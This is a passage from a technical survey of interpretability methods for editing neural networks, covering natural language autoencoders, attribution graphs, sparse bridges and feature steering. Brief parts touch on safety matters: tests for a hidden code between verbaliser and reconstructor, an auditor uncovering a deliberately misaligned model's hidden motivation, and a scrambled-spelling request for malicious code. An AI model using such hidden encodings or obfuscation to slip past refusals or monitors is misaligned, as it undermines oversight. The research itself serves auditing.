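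The averaged vector from the "doubt" edit produced no clear change in the number of doubtful paragraphs at any strength, whereas reversing the averaged "continue" vector nearly doubled that number at low strength. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, even though the edits look like opposites in English. Vitenko suggests that the "doubt" edit had little to add because the model was about to express doubt at all 35 places anyway. An edit's effect therefore depends on the activation it starts from as well as on its wording.

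Vitenko also made the effect of a few edited sentences permanent by using training data to change the model's weights. Vitenko had a steered Qwen3-8B solve 6,268 mathematics problems, then trained an unsteered copy on the shortest correct solutions. That copy used 33.2 per cent fewer tokens on new problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.85 points. Training on the model's shortest correct unsteered solutions reduced token use by only 0.2 per cent, so the difference came from the steered examples.

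None of this shows that the verbaliser's description was necessary. Vitenko did not test whether the reconstructor would produce an equally good vector from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing. The same doubt applies to the reward experiment. If handwritten sentences worked just as well, the reconstructor would be turning instructions into vectors, much as HyperSteer does. A successful edit would then be little evidence that the original description was correct.

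### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. The description that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited in the rhyme test included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges was not in the text. For Opus 4.6, the input supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, but only 28 per cent of claims that named a person or other entity and 24 per cent of claims about details. The errors are usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

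Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and ran the reconstructor on what remained. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy for checking individual claims.

The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* examines an NLA trained on Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions had no support in the input. Swapping these details for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072, so the reconstructor depended most on the details that were usually wrong. Changing an invented name in a description may therefore move the vector further than changing the theme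 the editor cares about.

Descriptions can become more accurate without making reconstruction worse. In the post's experiment, a reward for names and numbers that occur in the input raised the share that did from 12 to 42 per cent, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model judge the claims and reward the true ones. Applying this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout made them vague. Even the brief version made the NLA worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

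### Starting from false descriptions

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B showed that the reconstruction loss only weakly constrains the text. The researchers first trained one NLA in the usual way and another on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. For a text about Latin American textile pictures, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained both NLAs to reconstruct activations and had Claude judge whether the claims in their descriptions fitted the input.

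| Starting summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE at the end | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although more than 99 per cent of its claims remained implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. These results come from one fairly small model and 20,000 documents. The ordinary NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, which is another sign that better reconstruction does not always mean more truthful explanations.

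Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and it disappeared from all the descriptions within 100 training steps. False statements that Claude invents about a text can survive if they vary with the text in a regular way, because the reconstructor can learn the pattern and use it to get information about the text.

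A simpler explanation is that a few correct words are enough to reconstruct most of the vector. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it had to invent everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraphs of the summaries, which describe the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Editing the earlier paragraphs may therefore hardly change the vector.

### Tests for a hidden code

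If the verbaliser and the reconstructor shared a private code, an edit that made sense to a human reader could have an unrelated effect on the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. A code that relied on particular words or their order should fail when someone paraphrases the text, shuffles its points or translates it into French. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions and shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information.

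These tests are good evidence against a code hidden in the wording. They don't address the Qwen2.5-7B result, because a false statement is still false when paraphrased or translated into French. A reconstructor that had learned to associate Portuguese fishing villages with Latin American textiles might well pass these tests.

An edit can also change a lot when FVE falls only slightly, because FVE measures the whole vector, while steering uses only the difference between two similar vectors. Vitenko wrote five paraphrases of the "continue" edit, and the average cosine between the directions they produced was 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees. Edits with nearly the same meaning therefore pushed the network in noticeably different directions.

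### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the reconstruction test itself. A description passes if it lets the reconstructor pick out the right activation, whether or not it is right about what the activation does.

A description might have two parts: a statement that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

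Chalnev's results are consistent with this. In a test with 1,000 activations, the reconstruction from a description was closest to the correct activation 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet *Cycle consistent activation oracles* also gives an example in which Alice gives away apples in the text but Sarah gives away marbles in the description. Chalnev adds that a verbaliser can make its own inferences. If it can guess the text of a mathematics problem from the activation, it might solve the problem and report a result that the target network had not yet computed.

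Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's behaviour, so one could object that words about a state's role must matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words move the vector. On their reading, the vector may carry the content of the edit into the network much as a prompt stating that even numbers earn a penalty would. The experiment then shows that the activation influences the choice of number, but not whether the activation is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because all three could respond to the vector in the same way.

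This argument is convincing about the FVE but weaker against the steering experiments. Steering checks a prediction against the network's behaviour, which is the kind of test Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to find and remove the cause of a behaviour, but less to someone who only wants to change an output, because a vector can work even if the description it came from was partly wrong.

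There is independent evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor with an NLA found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent for auditors with other interpretability tools. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's text.

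Bazzani and Mossing also tested more directly whether descriptions reveal the causes of a model's behaviour. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark from that question to see whether the model's answer changed, and asked a language model to predict the result from the NLA description alone. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes that made the NLA better at other tasks helped. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the network would have done on a different input.

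## Editing a transparent replacement model

A description of one activation leaves out the steps between that activation and the output. Replacement models, which are readable stand-ins for all or part of a network, can cover those steps. Unlike a decision tree, the replacement models in this section copy the network's intermediate results as well as its final answers, so each of their parts has a known position in the network. An edit to one part can therefore be translated into a change to the network's activations at the same position, though the network may still respond differently from the replacement model.

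### Transcoders

Feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle to following a calculation through a transformer. A readable feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each of which applies its own non-linear function. Tracing features through such a block can therefore produce an unmanageably large circuit (the set of connected parts behind a behaviour), as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They replace the block with a transcoder, a wider substitute in which only a few units are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output:

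z = f(W_in × h + b_in)

predicted output = W_out × z + b_out

Here h is the block's input, and f is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which responds to one direction in the residual stream and adds another to it. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing* to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Haiku had 30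 million features and an error of 21.7 per cent.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They left out easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident, but the gap is still large. Small errors in early layers feed into later layers and grow. To match the original more closely, they correct the replacement for one input at a time.

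### A model that is exact on one input

The corrected version is a local replacement model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, build one for an image generator and set out the three substitutions that it needs:

1. Each normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before a block reads it, uses the scale recorded on this input.
2. Each attention block uses the attention pattern recorded on this input, meaning how much each token draws on each of the others.
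3. Each feed-forward block becomes its transcoder plus an error term, which is the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's prediction on this input.

The local model's output exactly equals the original model's on that input. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses, and the outputs would match even if it were untrained.

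For example, suppose a block computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2)

and the transcoder has learned 1.2 × max(0, x). At x = 3 the block returns 4 and the transcoder 3.6, so the error term is 0.4 and the local model also returns 4. Now someone changes an earlier feature so that x falls to 1. The block returns 1, but the local model returns 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. The error term was right only for x = 3, and the transcoder had also learned the wrong slope there. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

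### The attribution graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only non-linear steps left in the local model are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for the input. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

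where w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold (apart from constant terms), so the graph accounts for every active feature. A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

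The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes to the answer. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to features for a sum of around 92. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Together, these routes favour 95.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out how the network computes them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model continues with "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. The graph has edges from "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". Someone who planned an edit from this graph could therefore miss that changing the features for "Aunt" may change the answer. The gap is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph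 traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct.

The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, and an explanation of why Haiku answers a question has to include that suppression. Error nodes create a third gap, because they have no label and no incoming edges. When a user used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious code, error nodes made up almost the whole graph at the scrambled words, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the request.

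### Testing the graph on the original network

An intervention inside the local replacement model cannot test the graph, because the graph and the local model are the same calculation. If someone halves a feature's activation there, its outgoing edges halve too, and the features they feed into change by the amounts shown on the graph, until one crosses its threshold.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues make the change in the original network. They calculate how the altered feature would change the feed-forward outputs over a chosen range of layers, fix those outputs at the new values, and run the original network from the end of that range. They also keep the attention patterns fixed during this run, so the test doesn't measure changes in attention.

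Even when the edit is made in the original network, part of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Suppose that in the graph feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a token more likely. Suppressing A directly removes its contribution to B's input, so Ameisen and colleagues write that direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The effects on C and the token's probability are more informative, because they depend on the original network's later blocks.

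In the addition example, the researchers reversed the activation of the feature for a number ending in 6. As the graph implied, this suppressed the route for the last digit and left the route for approximate size mostly intact. Haiku answered 98. Adding the other number's last digit to itself would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, but it would not explain the result of reversing the feature for 9. That produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92. The graph correctly identified which part of the answer would change but gave no rule for the new digit.

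In a broader test on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn, on 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graph is fairly good at ranking which features matter to which. Ranking effects is a weaker test than predicting their size.

They then applied the same disturbance to the local model and the original and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The gap widened with each further layer, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders did not help, and their errors in size were worse. Edits often have to travel through many layers to reach the output, so these errors seriously limit the graph's use for calculating an edit's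 effect.

The individual case studies look more successful than these averages, partly because the tests are coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism.

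Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, provide evidence about effects that pass through intermediate features. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed features for the article. When the researchers set such features to zero in examples the model had got right, it became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in examples the model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", which models tend to write anyway.

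The researchers then froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could only affect the output directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, and an intervention does not automatically confirm those indirect paths in a graph.

### Predicted effects in an image generator

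Mazur and colleagues tested graphs on FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a written prompt. The network has separate streams for text and image in its first 19 blocks, and the researchers trained transcoders for both streams in 16 of them. Each graph explains the activation of one feature. The researchers then multiplied the activations of selected features by a chosen factor and let the rest of the network run normally, including its attention and 38 later blocks that the graphs do not cover. People judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

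One prediction was that changes to text features would work only early on, because these features carried on average 89.9 per cent of the attribution at the first step but 5.4 per cent at the last. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none of 36.

Another graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Reversing this feature alone never changed the result from a dog to a cat, which the researchers expected because other features still promoted a dog. The table compares this and other interventions with simpler alternatives.

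| Aim | Features changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a dog into a cat | Dog features only | 2.8% |
| Turn a dog into a cat | Inhibiting feature only | 0% |
| Turn a dog into a cat | Both | 36.1% |
| Produce an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign | None | 36.2% |
| Produce an unusual colour | "Red" feature only | 56.2% |
| Produce an unusual colour | "Red" and three features often active with it | 76.7% |
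| Produce an unusual colour | "Red" and three features from its graph | 82.1% |
| Leave the cat out of "a room without a cat" | None | 8.75% |
| Leave the cat out of "a room without a cat" | Amplified "emptiness" features | 12.5% |

The results for dogs and cats support the graph, but the combined intervention also used weaker settings than the others, so the added feature may not explain the whole difference. For colours, the graph was not significantly better than choosing features that are often active together with "red". The graph's features had fewer side effects, destroying the object in 13.8 per cent of pictures compared with 21.7 per cent for the alternative, but they destroyed a blue strawberry in all 30 attempts.

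Features also had effects that did not match their labels. When a prompt asked for five objects, the unaltered network drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "five" raised the average to 6.44, further from the target, and amplifying those for "four" raised it to 5.49. Features for larger numerals did produce more objects, so the features affected the number of objects but did not determine it exactly.

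These tests mostly show whether a feature matters and in which direction. The colour interventions multiplied activations by −80, far outside the range in which the local model matches the network. Mazur and colleagues chose their cases by browsing about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so the success rates do not describe graphs in general. For features in the image stream, error nodes carried 30 per cent of the explained activation and labelled features 46 per cent.

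### Bridges to a sparse model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid two of these gaps by replacing the whole network, including its attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and people can follow them directly. To isolate the circuit for a task, they fixed as many components as possible at their average activation while keeping performance on that task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss.

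One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, an early feed-forward block computes one value for whether the token is a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit therefore includes how the head finds the mark, which an attribution graph with fixed attention leaves out.

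A circuit in a sparse model explains that model, however, and a dense model trained separately could work differently. To connect them, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back. Besides ordinary next-token prediction, training penalises

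- errors in converting activations, in both directions
- differences from the dense model's output when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one
- differences from that output when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

An edit to the sparse model can then pass through the bridge. Gao and colleagues choose one channel, meaning one number in the sparse model's activations, and measure it on the original prompt and on a version with the feature of interest changed. At each token, they add to the dense model's activation

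s × (c′ − c) × r

where c and c′ are the channel's values on the original and the changed prompt, r is the bridge's vector for that channel (rescaled to suit the dense model), and s sets the strength between 0 and 1. If the channel goes from 2 to −1 and r is (0.5, 0.1), a full-strength edit adds (−1.5, −0.3). The mapping is linear, so half the strength adds half as much.

Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and shifted the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, the model had to predict whether a line of code would end in a colon, as "while True" does, or a new line, as "return True" does. They gave it "return True" and shifted a channel towards its value for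 "while True". The probability of a colon rose less steeply, which they describe as consistent with a partial edit.

The dense model may store some of its information about colons in directions that this channel does not cover. The training objective would allow this because it measures how well bridges convert complete activations, not changes to a single channel. A bridge can therefore convert ordinary activations well but still give an incomplete direction for an edit. Two reported cases are too few to tell whether the result for quotation marks or the one for the colon is more typical.

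Some further evidence suggests that sparse circuits can be informative about dense models. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of comparable ability, so replacing a whole frontier model this way is impractical.

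### Editing the network and redrawing the graph

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) reverses the order of the previous experiments by editing the network and looking for changes in the explanation. Friedman and Song use the small model Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder that other researchers had fitted to it. With an existing method, MEMIT, they overwrite weights in the feed-forward blocks of layers 3 to 10 so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They draw the attribution graph for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same transcoder both times.

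Many of the changes make sense. Features that respond to phrases such as "Louvre Museum in Paris" disappear from the later layers at the end of the prompt, and features for Rome appear there. A feature that promotes "Italy" appears at the words "Eiffel Tower". Other features that appear concern Roman history, mythology and the papacy, so the edit activated associations of Rome as well as its name.

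Most of the raw difference between the graphs is much less informative. Across 500 edits, 94.4 per cent of the feature nodes in the new graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song filtered out changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts, which reduced the share to 14.0 per cent. Some of the remaining features probably reflect the editing method. One was among the top features in 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated, and was in the layers and at the words where MEMIT writes.

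To check whether the selected features matter, the researchers changed them in the original, unedited model. For 24 edits, they activated the top 5 per cent of the features that had appeared. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. (The scores are the model's raw outputs for each token, relative to the average token.) Suppressing features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, but choosing features by influence lowered it almost as much, by 41.3. With the filter, choosing by influence lowered it more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8. Comparing the graphs therefore helped find features that promote a new answer, but not those that support the old one. Both sets of figures are optimistic because the researchers used the best strength and range of layers for each group.

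The edit also made the transcoder a worse description of the network. Friedman and Song measured this with the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph can trace to the input tokens without stopping at an error node. The median drop was about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, and the score barely changed on prompts about other facts. A more lenient measure, which also counts partly explained nodes, fell by only about 0.06 on prompts about the edited fact.

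Some of this damage is unavoidable with this method. In the first edited layer, the block's input is unchanged, so the old transcoder predicts the same output as before. The block's actual output has changed, and the whole difference goes into the error term. The local replacement model still matches the edited network exactly, but the edit enters the graph as an unlabelled error, and only its later effects appear as features. The old transcoder is therefore least reliable for checking an edit at the place where the edit was made.

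Friedman and Song tried to repair the transcoder by training it further on the edited model's activations, but the replacement score hardly recovered. They had used general Wikipedia text, on which a single changed fact makes almost no difference, and their stopping rule ended the training after only 100 steps. Training on text about the edited fact might work better, but it could also change what the features mean, so the old labels might no longer apply.

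## Steering a network with labelled features

The features in an attribution graph come from transcoders, but most work on steering with features uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites the activation at a single point in the network, so an editor can turn a feature up or down there without first tracing a circuit. The editor needs only a short label, such as "baseball" or "gender bias", and a number for how active the feature should be.

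### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has the same two steps as a transcoder, here called the encoder and the decoder, but its output ĥ approximates the activation h that it started from:

z = f(W_enc × h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec

As before, z is the list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature k has its own direction d_k, which is one column of W_dec, so ĥ is a constant plus the sum of each active feature's value times its direction. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), its training minimises

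‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term measures how much of the activation the SAE misses, and the second penalises it for using many features. The SAE always leaves some of the activation unexplained, and this remainder, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error.

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. Researchers usually label features in large numbers by asking a language model what the texts that activate each feature most strongly have in common. The standard check is to have a language model predict from the label which of a set of new texts will activate the feature, and to score the label by the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this check. Neither the labelling nor the check involves the network's output, so a label can get a perfect score even if nobody knows how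 turning up the feature changes that output.

### Clamping a feature and adding its direction

Clamping sets the feature's value to a chosen number α. In Jørgensen and Hansen's version, a program computes e, replaces z_k with α, decodes the edited list z′ and adds the error back:

new activation = W_dec × z′ + b_dec + e

The decoder is linear, so every other feature cancels out, and the result is the same as

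new activation = h + (α − z_k) × d_k

The second method skips the encoder and adds the feature's direction with a fixed strength c:

new activation = h + c × d_k

Suppose a "baseball" feature has a value of 2 at one token and 12 at another. Clamping it to 10 strengthens the feature at the first token, by adding 8 × d_k (the feature's direction), but weakens it at the second, by subtracting 2 × d_k. To avoid these changes of sign, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds the direction instead of clamping the feature.

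Adding a direction leaves the reconstruction error in place because h itself stays in the formula. Clamping preserves the error only if the program puts it back. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise a feature's value and pass on the decoder's output alone, so the network receives

new activation = h + (change in z_k) × d_k − e

With this formula, even an edit of size zero changes the activation, and the effect of steering includes the effect of the SAE's mistakes.

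### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature's label describes the inputs that make the SAE's encoder produce a large value. Editing the feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the later layers determine how this affects the output. Training connects the encoder and decoder only through the quality of the reconstruction. A feature can therefore be active on every mention of a topic even if adding its direction doesn't make the network write about that topic.

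Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they multiply its direction by the network's output matrix, as though there were no later layers, and list the 20 tokens that it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the network the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They compute

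P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, and subtract the value of P without steering from the value with it.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models and rarely found one with both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, which is active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. At medium strength it has little effect, and at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

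Wang and colleagues looked for the same gap across whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs for three language models and ranked them by how well their labels predicted activations and by how well their features steered. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, this means that about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs were in the same order on both rankings, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship was clearest in SAEs with about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54), and there was no clear relationship in those with 160 or more.

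They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent compared with selecting them by output score. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

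In one image network, a well-fitting label was only weak evidence that a feature would steer as expected. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues labelled 65,536 features of an image encoder in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). To test steering, they gave a white image to a language model connected to the encoder, set one feature to a fixed value, asked for a one-word description and measured how closely the answer matched the feature's label. They found that 18.8 per cent of the features scored above average on both label fit and steering, while another 19.9 per cent scored above average only on label fit. By these figures, 49 per cent of the features with well-fitting labels steered better than average, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

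Sometimes an SAE has no feature for the concept someone wants to edit. Kulkarni and colleagues found no matching feature for 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts in two lists related to the SAE's training images. They add the missing concepts with a concept bottleneck, a layer with units that people define in advance.

### Comparison with prompting and other baselines

The simplest alternative to steering is to ask for the desired output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two using 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features at each of four layers. A steered model had to respond to ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

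score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is 0 if any part is 0, so an answer that only repeats "baseball" scores 0. Because the concepts are the features' labels, the benchmark also tests whether a label predicts what its feature does.

Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894 and SAE features scored 0.165. Even a very simple steering vector, difference-in-means, did better than the SAEs, scoring 0.239. It is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The table gives the results for the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, alongside later results from Arad and colleagues. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and ReFT-r1 trains a steering direction on examples.

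| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature whose activation best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the SAEs' average score for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance. Their steering score did not improve, falling slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

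Arad and colleagues report that filtering features by output score improves steering two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered results with earlier scores from Wu and colleagues. Their own unfiltered run scored much higher than Wu and colleagues' did, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model's judgements are unstable. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. It also discards concepts whose features have low output scores, so the filtered averages apparently cover an easier set of concepts than the scores for prompting or LoRA.

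The most recent comparison, by Jørgensen and Hansen in May 2026, is more favourable to SAEs. They relabelled features using tags, such as "baseball", that people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark, though prompting was still better. Leaving out the filter on output scores made little difference, so at least some of the gap between labels and effects comes from poor labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the strength for each feature separately, so their results don't describe a typical feature.

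Prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for products.

### Steering social bias

The label "gender bias" doesn't make clear whether turning the feature up should make the model more biased or less, whereas a label such as "baseball" suggests what the effect should be. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, measuring the model's bias and general knowledge at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, knowledge scores changed little for any feature. Outside that range they fell sharply, and at extreme strengths the model could become unusable.

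Within the usable range, several features did roughly what their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from a strength of −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Doing the same with a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points. A feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test without lowering accuracy on that test. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17 per cent, the largest reported reduction, but overall bias by only about 3 per cent.

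The feature labelled "gender bias awareness" is active on discussions of gender bias, but turning it up increased the model's gender bias by 10 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. The automated label described the topic of the texts that activate the feature, which doesn't determine whether turning it up raises or lowers bias. Age bias also rose, by 13 per cent, although the feature is not necessarily active when the topic is age.

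The side effects were sometimes larger than the intended ones. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration raised it by 3.9. This side effect would not have shown up in a test that used only abortion questions. Preliminary experiments with prompts produced side effects of comparable size, so steering may be no worse than prompting in this respect. All these results are noisy estimates from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers applied the steering to the user's question as well as the model's answer.

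### Removing features that should not matter

Labels may be more useful for removing information than for adding it, because removal depends on knowing where the information is. In *Sparse feature circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the features that contributed most to its decisions, judged which concerned gender rather than profession, and set those to zero. The classifier then became much better at identifying professions in biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, and the researchers didn't have to collect new examples to break the correlation.

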